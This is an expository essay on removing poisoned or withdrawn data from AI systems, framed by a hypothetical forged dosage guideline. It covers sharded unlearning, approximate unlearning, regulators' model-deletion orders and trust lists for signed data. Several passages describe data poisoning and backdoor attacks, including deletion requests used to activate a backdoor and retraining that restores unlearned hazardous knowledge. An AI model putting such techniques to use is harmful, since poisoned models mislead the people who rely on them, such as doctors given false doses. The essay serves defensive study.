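The 5 mg figure can stay because the handbook supports it. With the forged guideline, the same query would give 50 mg. No handbook supports that figure, so its label is only *a*·*b*. When the guideline is withdrawn, the label becomes 0 and the database deletes the figure.

A list of a result's sources wouldn't be enough to tell whether the result survives when one of them is withdrawn. In an example from Green and colleagues, two results have the labels 2*s*² + *rs* and 2*r*² + *rs*. A list would give the sources of both as *r* and *s*, but withdrawing *r* reduces the first label to 2*s*² and the second to 0, so only the first result survives.

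A semiring is a set of values that can be added and multiplied under the usual rules of arithmetic, but not necessarily subtracted. Many kinds of label follow these rules, so the database can work out the formula once and substitute different values later without rerunning the query. Substituting true or false shows whether a result survives, and substituting whole numbers shows how many times it appears. In a talk the same year, Green and colleagues said one of their purposes was deletion propagation, which means carrying a deletion through to everything computed from the deleted row.

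The method depends on accurate labels. If the handbook's publisher copied its figure from the guideline, *c* should have been *a*, and nothing supports the result after the withdrawal. The algebra also doesn't cover queries that look for missing data. A list of drugs with no known maximum dose could get longer when the guideline is withdrawn, so the hospital would have to run that query again.

Withdrawals are simpler to handle in a retrieval index, because each passage normally comes from one document. When a model summarizes three documents, nobody can be sure which ones it drew on, so the cautious choice is to label the summary as derived from all three. If any of them is withdrawn, the summary must then be regenerated, which takes seconds.

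### Why this fails for a model's weights

In basic form, each training step changes a model's weights, or parameters, as follows:

$$
\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g(\theta_t, B_t)
$$

where *θ*<sub>t</sub> stands for all the weights at step *t*, *B*<sub>t</sub> is the small batch of documents used in that step, *g* is the correction the program computes from them, and *η* sets its size. If the guideline is in batch 1,000, it may change every weight. Step 1,001 then computes its correction from the changed weights, and so do all later steps. Reversing the correction from step 1,000 wouldn't undo these later effects.

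In the database notation, every model weight would be labeled with the product of all the training documents' labels. Withdrawing a document would set its label to 0, which would make the whole product 0, so each withdrawal would mean recomputing the entire model. That result is technically correct but useless for a training set of hundreds of millions of documents.

### Training in shards

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed limiting in advance how far each document's influence can spread. Their method is called SISA, for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated:

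1. The developer divides the data at random into *S* equal parts, called shards.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, and the models exchange nothing.
3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the model before adding each slice.
4. To answer a question, it runs all the models and takes a majority vote.

To remove the guideline, the developer deletes it from its shard, returns to the model saved before training on the slice that contained it, and retrains from there. This is called exact unlearning because the process is as likely to produce any particular model as if the guideline had never been in the data.

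One deletion affects one shard, so the developer retrains about 1/*S* of the whole, or less if the slice came late. Several deletions may fall in different shards. If *K* deletions fall at random, each misses a given shard with probability 1 − 1/*S*, so the expected share to retrain is

$$
1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^K
$$

With 20 shards and 10 deletions, about 40% of the shards would need retraining on average. With 60 deletions, 95% would, which fits the researchers' finding that the speed-up disappears once there are about three times as many deletions as shards.

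A single guideline can easily exceed this limit, because other websites copy it. A hundred copies scattered over 20 shards would on average affect more than 99% of the training. The developer could put all known copies in the same shard, but only if it had identified them before training. Bourtoule and colleagues also consider grouping the data that people are most likely to withdraw. They warn that this could make a model less fair, since people from groups the model treats badly may be especially likely to withdraw their data.

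They tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each:

| Task | Deletions | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting shopping behaviour | 8 | 4.63 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Reading house numbers | 18 | 2.45 times | Under 2 percentage points |
| Recognising 1,000 kinds of object | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

For the object task, the model gets five guesses per picture. Accuracy drops because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which matters more when the task is hard.

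Storage grows with the number of slices. Twenty shards of 50 slices each require about 1,000 saved models. For a language model with 13 billion parameters at two bytes each, that would be 26 terabytes. The developer would also have to run 20 models for every answer.

Starting from a model already trained on public data reduces the accuracy loss from sharding. With ten shards, Bourtoule and colleagues reduced the loss to about four percentage points when the model had one guess per input. But sharding covers only the training done after that starting point. If the withdrawn guideline was in the public data, the developer has to retrain the starting model and everything built on it. Research on the method still uses models far smaller than a modern assistant. For example, *Machine Unlearning for Class Removal through SISA-based Deep Neural Network Architectures* (2026) tests variants on image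 classifiers.

The guarantee also assumes that people don't choose what to delete after seeing how the model behaves. *Adaptive Machine Unlearning* (2021) changes the method to cover deletions chosen this way. Deletion requests can also be used as an attack. Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, describe an attacker who spreads a weak malicious signal through the training data and later asks for harmless items to be deleted, which strengthens the signal into a working backdoor. Checking a signature on the request wouldn't stop this attack if the attacker had supplied the harmless items.

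### Adjusting a finished model

Most language models are not trained in shards, so researchers try to remove material by training the finished model a little further. This method, called approximate unlearning, takes far less computation than retraining from scratch. Tests usually measure how much of the removed material the model still produces and how well it answers other questions. Some also measure how easily the removed material can be recovered.

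A model can do very well on the first two and badly on the third. *BLADE* (2026) tests its own method and seven others on a benchmark called TOFU. On one task, with a 3-billion-parameter model, an AI judge gave BLADE a combined score of 0.970, while the next best method, PDU, scored 0.828. The researchers then trained models from both methods on the removed material for one pass, and both did worse. This test is harsh, because any model learns something from material it is given again. A fairer comparison would give the same training to a model that had never seen the material.

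Other evidence avoids that problem. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, cites earlier research which found that a small amount of further training on related but harmless data can also bring removed information back. The survey concludes that current methods often suppress knowledge instead of erasing it. If the company trains its model to stop recommending the forged 100 mg dose, and the hospital then fine-tunes the model on ordinary questions about medicines, the model might start recommending that dose again.

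*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes that further training can restore removed knowledge because unlearning mostly changes the dominant components of a model's internal representations, the directions in which they vary most. Further training easily reverses those changes. The researchers' method targets the minor components instead. In tests that included hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity, less of the removed knowledge came back than with earlier methods, but the method does not guarantee that none will.

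Backdoors can be just as hard to remove. *MUBox* (2025) tests whether unlearning can repair a small image classifier after data poisoning. One method kept the model accurate when removing 2,500 mislabelled pictures, but not 5,000. Results for backdoors also varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings. The tests assume that the developer already knows which items are poisoned, but a developer who learns of one forged guideline may not know about the attacker's other 249 documents.

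Checking whether unlearning worked is also difficult. The *SoK* survey reports that attacks that feed the model specially tuned numbers instead of words can't reliably audit unlearning. Tuning the input resembles training, so the output may not show what the model still remembered.

Certified removal offers a mathematical guarantee. (No certificate authority is involved.) For any set *T* of possible models, it requires

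$$
e^{-\varepsilon} \le \frac{P(\text{adjusted model is in } T)}{P(\text{model retrained without the item is in } T)} \le e^{\varepsilon}
$$

With *ε* = 0.1, the two probabilities differ by at most about 10%, so an observer could hardly tell the adjusted model from a retrained one. In the version that Bourtoule and colleagues describe, the developer makes one calculated correction to the weights and hides the small remaining error with random noise. In 2019 this worked for simple models such as linear regression. More complex models needed a first stage trained either on public data, which the guarantee didn't cover, or with separate privacy protection. The method therefore doesn't help with a guideline that was in a language model's original training data.

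Suppression may be enough when the source was forged, if the model reliably stops giving the false dose and nobody trains it further. It is less adequate when a licence has ended, because the company would still be using what the model learned from the guideline.

### Identifying the models that learned from it

If the training records are missing, the agency might try to work out from a model's answers whether the company trained it on the guideline. Pang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Sourcing*, distinguish two approaches. One works on any finished model and estimates which part of the training data most affected an answer *y* to a question *x*. In simplified form, it looks for the part *T*<sub>0</sub> of the training set *T* that maximises

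$$
\frac{\partial P(y \mid x, T)}{\partial T_0}
$$

that is, the part for which a small change would most alter the probability of that answer. Pang and colleagues call the conclusions "inherently probabilistic". The method also needs a list of candidate documents, which an outsider usually doesn't have.

An outsider can do something cruder and ask many models for the maximum dose. Suppose 5% of models learned from the forgery, 30% of those answer 100 mg, and 3% of the others give the same answer by mistake. (These figures are invented.) The probability that a model answering 100 mg learned from the forgery is then

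$$
\frac{0.05 \times 0.30}{0.05 \times 0.30 + 0.95 \times 0.03} \approx 0.34
$$

This would justify asking the developer for its records, but it doesn't prove anything. The test would also miss 70% of the affected models.

The other approach is to put a marker in the data before training. The agency could include a distinctive invented phrase in each edition and later check whether a model can complete it. Pang and colleagues consider markers more reliable evidence, provided they survive training. But a model that fails to complete the phrase may still have been trained on the guideline, and a forger has no reason to include a marker. After a licence ends, the company also has to deal with models whose answers show no trace of the guideline, and it can identify those models only from training records.

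### Models that regulators ordered deleted

Some regulators have avoided the technical problem by ordering companies to delete the whole model, which lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. Mondaq's *Artificial Intelligence And Algorithmic Disgorgement* traces the practice to 2019, when the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Cambridge Analytica to delete algorithms derived from Facebook users' data.

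The photo app Everalbum is a clearer example for AI. The FTC accused the company of keeping photos from closed accounts and using face recognition without proper consent. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order* required the company to delete, within 90 days, any model developed "in whole or in part" with biometric data from the app's users. Under this wording, the company couldn't keep a model on the grounds that most of its training data was lawful. FTC commissioner Rohit Chopra, quoted in World Privacy Forum's *FTC proposes precedent setting face recognition settlement*, called the order a correction, since earlier settlements had let companies keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data.

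As proof that it had deleted the models, Everalbum had to give the FTC a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury, but the order didn't require a technical test. The company also had to keep records showing compliance, hand them over within ten days of a request, and let FTC staff interview its employees.

The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) gave Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition in its shops, 45 days to delete the images and any models derived from them, and to swear that it had done so. Within 60 days, Rite Aid also had to identify every outside recipient except government bodies, tell them to delete the images and anything derived from them, and demand written confirmation. This amounts to a recall through a lineage graph, and it depends on Rite Aid knowing who received what. Rite Aid's chief executive had to certify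 each year that the company was following the order. Independent assessors had to examine its information security programme, but the order did not require them to confirm that the models had been deleted.

South Korea's privacy regulator, the PIPC, made a similar order in January 2025. The payment service Kakao Pay had sent Alipay the data of about 40 million users without their consent, and Alipay had used it to build a model that scored how likely each user was to miss a payment. According to the PIPC, Alipay received all users' data every day and kept updating the model with it. IAPP's *South Korea's PIPC flexes its muscles* reports that the regulator ordered the model destroyed. In June 2026 a Seoul court rejected Kakao Pay's challenge to its separate penalties, Edaily reports.

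Companies sometimes delete models without being ordered to. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) reports that Clarifai, a face-recognition company, received the photos from OkCupid in 2014 without the users' knowledge. In April 2026, after the FTC had settled with OkCupid, Clarifai certified to the FTC that it had deleted the photos. It told a congresswoman's office that it had also deleted the models trained on them. Nobody outside the company knows whether other models derived from the deleted ones are still in use.

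These models all had narrow purposes, and regulators have been more cautious with general language models. Mondaq's *Canadian Privacy Regulators Publish Findings And Guidance On OpenAI Privacy Compliance* reports that Canadian authorities found OpenAI had trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on personal data without valid consent and had not given people an adequate way to have their data deleted. The regulators responded with recommendations. Deleting a model used by millions would harm many people who had no part in the violation, much as removing DigiNotar harmed its honest customers.

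A sworn statement is an attestation backed by the threat of prosecution. Cryptography can't replace it, because no signature or hash can show that a company has kept no copy of a file. But a company can offer better evidence about a replacement model. Attested training records could show which dataset the model was trained on, and an auditor could search that dataset for the guideline and edited copies of it.

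### Recalling the model

The company can also withdraw the model, much as a certificate authority revokes a certificate, by signing a statement that the model with a given digest was trained on a forged guideline. The hospital's software checks for such statements regularly and stops using the model when it finds one. The guideline still affects the weights, but the hospital no longer relies on them. Copies on computers that never check would keep running. A quantised or fine-tuned version has a different digest, so the company needs the lineage graph to find and list those versions too.

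The hospital still has to deal with the advice its assistant gave during the six months. If the forged passage came from the retrieval index, and the hospital kept a record of what it sent to the model, it can find every answer that used the passage and contact the doctors who received it. If the dose came from the model's weights, there is no passage to search for, so the hospital would have to review every answer about that drug since it began using the model.

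## Who could act as the trusted authority for AI data

A hospital's software must accept a recall notice for a forged guideline from the medicines agency and ignore one from an impostor, so someone has to decide in advance whose signing keys to trust. A few browser makers do this for websites through their root programmes. Nobody does it for AI data as a whole. C2PA's trust list covers only signed media, and the 2025 government guidance treats a trust infrastructure for crawled data as still to come.

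### The web's five advantages

The web's hierarchy works because of five conditions, and AI data meets only some of them:

| Condition | On the web | For AI data |
|---|---|---|
| One narrow claim that software can check | This applicant controls this domain | Holds for "this key signed this file". Fails for truth, permission and authority to instruct |
| A single system of names | Domain names | Holds for publishers with a website. Fails for most photographers, authors and old texts |
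| A few gatekeepers able to exclude a CA | Browser makers | Missing, but large AI developers could build it |
| Public logs | Many browsers reject unlogged certificates | The technology exists, but nobody rejects unlogged data |
| Cheap automated renewal | Software renews free certificates | Holds for keys. Fails wherever a person has to judge the claim |

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) limits Chrome's root store to authenticating web servers. Since June 2026 the policy has called for phasing out CA hierarchies that also serve other purposes, such as secure email. An AI company therefore can't simply reuse Chrome's list to check signed documents. CAs for data need their own list, even if some of the same companies appear on both.

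A publisher can identify itself by its web domain. *Privacy for C2PA signers* (Paquin, 2026) suggests that a signer make a certificate without a certificate authority and publish it on the signer's own website. Anyone who fetches the certificate over an ordinary encrypted connection then has good evidence that the domain's owner chose that key. This needs no new authority, but domains change hands. A developer who checks a 2026 document in 2031 has to know who controlled the domain in 2026, so somebody should log the key when the publisher first uses it.

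Exclusion is harder to use as a sanction for AI data than on the web. When a browser maker drops a certificate authority (CA), the affected websites can get new certificates elsewhere and keep the same names. If an AI company drops a publisher, it loses the publisher's text. I think this is the best reason to have CAs for data, since an AI company can be strict with a CA without losing the documents of every publisher that used it.

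Automation works for claims that a machine can recheck. From March 2027, Google will require certificate authorities in its root store to offer automated certificate issuance and renewal, and to demonstrate this with public test certificates renewed at least every 30 days. A medicines agency could automatically renew a claim such as "edition 3 is in force" in the same way, until someone at the agency stops the renewals. But a machine can't recheck a claim such as "this journal owns the article", so renewing it automatically would only repeat an old legal opinion.

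### Who could do the browser makers' job

A browser maker also evaluates and oversees the certificate authorities (CAs) on its list. According to Google's *Apply for Inclusion*, a CA's value to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of including it. Google can remove a CA at its own discretion, but neither Google nor anyone else can grant exceptions to the industry's common rules. Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) announces that, for audit periods starting on or after 1 July 2027, website CAs must obtain a report that describes each control, how the auditor tested it, and what failed. This extra detail is worth having because DigiNotar passed its audits despite weak passwords.

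Five kinds of organisation could do this job for AI data:

| Candidate | Incentive | Power to exclude | Who can hold it to account |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI developers | Avoid poisoned models, but also get more data cheaply | Full control of what they train on and retrieve | Customers, regulators and courts, if they can see the choices |
| Model and dataset hosts | Be known for safe downloads, but also attract uploads | Files on their own sites | Users, who can go elsewhere |
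| Industry coalitions | Make members' products work together | Products that want the coalition's approval | Mainly their own members |
| Governments | Legal certainty, and in some countries control of speech | The force of law within their borders | Courts and voters, where these are independent |
| Sector bodies | Protect the reputation of their field | Sources in one subject | Their members, and the state if they are public bodies |

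AI developers are closest to the position of browser makers, because their software decides which data to accept. But a developer that decides which attestations of permission to believe has a conflict of interest, because it can gain from a doubtful licence. A browser maker gains nothing from a forged bank certificate. The public also can't inspect a developer's decisions as it can inspect a browser's root store. Developers could fix part of this by publishing their trust lists and the reasons for each removal.

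Hosts are well placed to withdraw a bad dataset, since they can take it down and warn the accounts that downloaded it. They are less able to confirm that a developer has permission to use the data. *The Data Provenance Initiative* found that licence labels on hosting sites were often wrong, and a host never sees pages that a developer crawls for itself.

C2PA is the industry coalition with the most experience. C2PA (2025) explains that it set up its own trust list because websites and media provenance are different problems, and that certificate authorities and product makers must sign a legal agreement to take part. The agreement gives C2PA some power over members that break the rules, but C2PA's own accountability is weaker. WITNESS, a human rights group that took part in the coalition, describes its members as mainly technology and news media companies in *Embedding Human Rights in Technical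 Standards* (2025). In July 2025, shortly after C2PA's conformance programme opened, World Privacy Forum's *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* found very little public information about the programme's testing criteria or who managed the trust list. C2PA has since published requirements.

C2PA's list could become nearly compulsory without any law requiring it. AI Frontiers' *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label* notes that neither the EU's nor California's labelling law names C2PA, but that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have indicated they will adopt it. *Semantic Non-Assembly* (2026), which proposes a different authentication system, describes a realistic danger that a state or company could take control of the governing body. It recommends capping how many validators one owner can have, spreading validators across countries, and keeping commercial content interests out of governance. The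 last rule would probably exclude many of C2PA's members.

Sector bodies would vouch for signers only in their own field, which is easier than vouching for them on every subject. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news, already has a list of verified news publishers. An association of medicines regulators could similarly list each national agency's key. The hospital would accept those keys only for dosage guidelines. Unlike a web certificate, a place on the list would indicate that the signer is reliable on that subject. If an intruder took over the list, the hospital's data on other subjects would be unaffected.

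A professional body may also keep out newcomers and critics. A journal that attacks the drug industry might have trouble getting onto a list that the industry's allies control. Most of the web, including hobbyists' blogs and local history sites, has no suitable body. I would use sector lists for retrieval in fields such as medicine and law, but not to cover a whole training set.

### The EU's legal trust lists

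The European Union already runs state-backed trust lists under eIDAS, its regulation on electronic identification and trust services. They cover companies that issue certificates for signatures, for seals (an organisation's equivalent of a signature) and for websites, among other services. To offer a "qualified" service, a company goes through these steps:

1. An accredited assessor audits the company, and repeats the audit at least every 24 months.
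2. The national supervisory body enters the company and its service in that country's trusted list.
3. The country publishes the list in a signed form that software can process.
4. The European Commission publishes a list of the national lists, so that software anywhere can find them all.

The European Commission's *EU Trusted Lists* explains that a provider is qualified only if it appears on one of the lists, which lawyers call constitutive effect. A medicines agency could buy a qualified certificate for its seal and sign its guideline under its legal name, which a camera's certificate doesn't allow.

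The lists can also be used to check old documents. They include each service's past status as well as its current one, according to *Participation in a scheme*, a page from ETSI, Europe's telecommunications standards institute. A developer in 2031 can therefore see whether the agency's certificate issuer was qualified in 2026. Chrome's root store can't be used this way because Google removes a phased-out root once no valid site certificate depends on it, and is gradually removing all roots whose keys are more than 15 years old.

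Governments can also require others to accept their list, and this caused a long dispute. In 2021 the Commission proposed requiring browsers to recognise qualified website certificates and display the owner's identity. Mozilla (2023) published an industry letter objecting that the draft barred browsers from setting extra conditions and could force them to accept CAs they had removed for repeated failures. More than 500 scientists signed another open letter. Supporters pointed to the legal vetting and liability behind the certificates, and some called the critics' claims disinformation.

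*EU Policies Meet Global Practices* (Dikshit, Hölzmer et al., 2025) maps 20 arguments from both sides and reports interviews with 15 experts. It finds that many of the arguments depend on how browsers and governments put the law into practice. Several prominent objections were to a draft that differed from the regulation the EU adopted in 2024. A 2025 technical specification allows two arrangements. In one, the qualified certificate secures the connection itself, and its issuer must be in the browser's root store and on a national list. In the other, an ordinary certificate secures the connection and a separate qualified certificate identifies the owner.

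The second arrangement would work for AI data too. A developer could use its own list to decide which signing keys are secure enough, and an EU list to find out which legal entity holds them. Having two gatekeepers is useful in practice. Fina, for example, was on an EU list, but most browser makers had never accepted it. However, browsers, but not AI developers, must recognise qualified certificates, and eIDAS doesn't cover a medicines agency in Kenya or Brazil unless the agency buys a certificate from an EU provider.

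### One hierarchy or several

The advantage of a single hierarchy is clearest after a break-in, because everyone knows which organisation has to act. Software that follows that organisation's list can stop accepting a compromised certificate authority after one update. A hospital, for example, has one place to check for revocations and one organisation to complain to.

The same organisation could also remove a newspaper that a government dislikes from its trusted list, and software everywhere would stop trusting the newspaper. Defenders of hierarchy can answer that the rules should confine each authority to one subject, require published reasons and an appeal, and let relying parties add their own keys. These rules would protect a hospital with a security team, but they would help the newspaper much less, because few readers or AI companies would add its key by hand.

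Competing lists avoid the single point of control, and the web partly works this way already. *Certificate Root Stores* (2021) describes growing differences between the major root stores, which it attributes to ethical principles, politics and business considerations. The obvious objection is that nobody is clearly responsible and the hospital has to choose. It could instead combine the lists. Suppose there are three, and each independently has a 5% chance of accepting a dishonest CA and a 20% chance of rejecting an honest small one. (These figures are invented.) If the hospital requires two of the three to accept a CA, the probability that it accepts the dishonest one is

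$$
3 \times 0.05^2 \times 0.95 + 0.05^3 \approx 0.007
$$

or 0.7%, and the probability that it rejects the honest one falls to about 10%. Both are better than with one list. If it accepts any CA that appears on at least one list, the honest CA is almost always safe, but the dishonest one gets in 14% of the time. The advantage shrinks if the lists copy each other's decisions.

In a web of trust, people sign statements about keys they have checked themselves instead of relying on official lists, and a stranger accepts a key if a chain of such statements leads to it. If each person in a chain of five is right 95% of the time, the whole chain is right only 0.95<sup>5</sup>, or 77%, of the time. An attacker can also create a thousand keys and use them to vouch for each other. Supporters reply that these keys are harmless unless someone in the genuine network vouches for one. That works among researchers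 who meet at conferences, but the operator of a crawler does not personally know the people who run the millions of sites it visits.

Public logs can reduce the need for gatekeepers by letting everyone see what each key has signed, but they don't remove it. Korzhitskii and Carlsson (2020), in *Characterizing the Root Landscape of Certificate Transparency Logs*, found that the operators of certificate logs keep their own root lists and log only certificates that lead back to those roots. A log open to everybody could fill up with junk, and the hospital would still have to decide which signers to believe. But a log makes bad decisions visible, whoever makes them, so I would want logs under any of these arrangements.

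### When a signature exposes its author

An authority that can identify who signed a guideline can also identify who signed footage of a protest. WITNESS's *Reclaiming Trust Together* (2026) introduces the group's report on surveillance through Content Credentials. The report describes seven scenarios and traces the harm to misuse of regulation, capture of the system's design, and faulty implementation. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) quotes one scenario at length. In it, a documentary filmmaker gives her name when she installs an editing program. By default, the program attaches her account details to every file she exports, and she has never opened the panel where she could turn this off. She films a confrontation between managers and workers and tries to send the clip anonymously to a press freedom organisation, but the file includes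 her name.

The scenario is fictional, but it does not require broken cryptography or malice from the software company. Other risks in the report build up over time. Someone could map a photographer's movements by combining the places, times and device identifiers recorded in the photographer's published pictures, even if no single picture reveals much. A government could also require journalists to register their identities before their work can carry verified credentials, without any change to C2PA's specification.

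Paquin compares four ways to hide a signer's identity and has built prototypes of the last two:

| Method | Can viewers link two works by the same signer? | Can the certificate's issuer trace the signer? | Works with C2PA today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A self-made certificate under a pseudonym | Yes | There is no outside issuer | Yes |
| A new certificate for every file | No | Yes | Yes, and Google's Pixel 10 does this |
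| Selective disclosure with BBS signatures | No | No | No |
| A zero-knowledge proof about an ordinary certificate | No | No | Signing does, but current validators can't check the result |

A news agency can use a BBS signature to sign a credential containing several facts about a photographer. The photographer can later prove only one of these facts, such as "works for this agency", and bind the proof to a picture. Even the agency can't tell which photographer made the proof, so a court can't force it to reveal the name. But if the agency had only two photographers in the city that day, the proof doesn't protect their anonymity very well.

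Anonymity also makes revocation harder. The zero-knowledge method hides the certificate's serial number and shows that the certificate was valid when someone anonymised the picture. If it later turns out that the camera's key was stolen, a viewer may be unable to tell which anonymous pictures were signed with it. The viewer would have to reject everything from that issuer or keep accepting the forgeries. Researchers may find a way to combine anonymity with revocation, but anonymous certificates would have made Nikon's recall even harder.

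Redaction lets a publisher remove a statement, such as the location, from a picture's credentials. C2PA's *Due Diligence Actions* lists it among the coalition's privacy protections and says that C2PA workflows require no sensitive information. According to the World Privacy Forum, nobody can redact the record of edits, and the new credential shows that something was removed and often what kind of information it was. In its own assessment of harms, C2PA accepts that redacted information may still be accessible in some cases. A program that left the filmmaker's name out unless she chose to add it would have helped her more than any of these techniques.

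Legal identity systems can offer pseudonyms too. The eIDAS text on the law firm Osborne Clarke's website allows a signature certificate to carry a pseudonym instead of a name. The pseudonym hides the signer's identity from readers, but an issuer that checked that identity could still reveal it.

### When unsigned work looks suspect

People who avoid these risks by not signing may face a different one. The World Privacy Forum warns that missing credentials can count against a work and its creator. It cites an electoral researcher who had used C2PA on an election observation mission and thought that "unknown origin" warnings would confuse viewers and cause distrust. It also reports that one camera maker planned to offer signing only to selected media outlets, through a separate licence. A freelancer with the same camera would then look less trustworthy only because they could not sign their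 pictures.

Paquin expects platforms to favour media with a verified origin, much as the web moved from unencrypted to encrypted connections. But the owner of an unencrypted site could fix the problem in an afternoon with a free certificate, while nobody can go back and sign a photograph from 2009 in the camera that took it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the better approach of treating a credential as evidence when it is present and inferring nothing from its absence. An AI company can apply this by giving extra weight to sources with a good signature without penalising those that have none. The extra weight still pushes unsigned sources down a ranked list of search results, so the hospital should reserve some places for them.

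### What signing costs, and what a signed-only model would lose

The cheapest option for a small publisher is to put a signing key on its own website. Let's Encrypt provides the web certificate for free, and open-source software can do the signing. EU law defines a trust service as one normally provided for payment. The World Privacy Forum reports that engineers described adding C2PA as non-trivial and saw a need for long-term resources, but it gives no price. There seems to be no published estimate of what any of these options would cost a small publisher in total.

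Most of the cost is probably fixed, which favours large publishers. If setting up and maintaining signatures took €1,000 of staff time a year (again an invented figure), a patients' charity with 50 leaflets would pay €20 per leaflet, and a newspaper with 100,000 articles would pay one cent per article. The charity's web host could sign on its behalf for almost nothing, but then the signature might show only that the leaflet came from that host, and the charity might never know that the host had signed anything.

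Nobody appears to have measured how much of the web's text carries a signature either, so the loss to a model is also a matter of assumption. Souly and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter model needed 260 billion tokens, or 20 per parameter. If 1% of that text were signed, a developer that accepted nothing else would have 2.6 billion tokens, enough at the same ratio for a model with

$$
\frac{2.6 \times 10^9}{20} = 130 \text{ million parameters}
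$$

which is a hundredth of the size. Developers can reuse text and buy more from signed sources, so this overstates the loss somewhat. It also leaves out what kind of text would go. The model would lose nearly everything from before publishers began to sign, and much of what people write in languages and places with few well-funded publishers. Archives could sign old texts to show that they hold authentic copies, though not that the original authors signed them.

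In return, the developer would get less safety than it might expect, because an attacker who stole just one of a thousand publishers' keys could still plant 250 documents. That makes the trade-off a poor one for pretraining a general model.

Retrieval is different, because an index can be small and the hospital can set a separate rule for each subject. If the hospital answers questions about maximum doses only from guidelines signed by medicines agencies, it loses little useful information and excludes most forgeries. For a rare disease, the only useful source may be an unsigned case report from 1987. The assistant should still be able to find that report, and should tell the doctor that nobody has verified where it came from.
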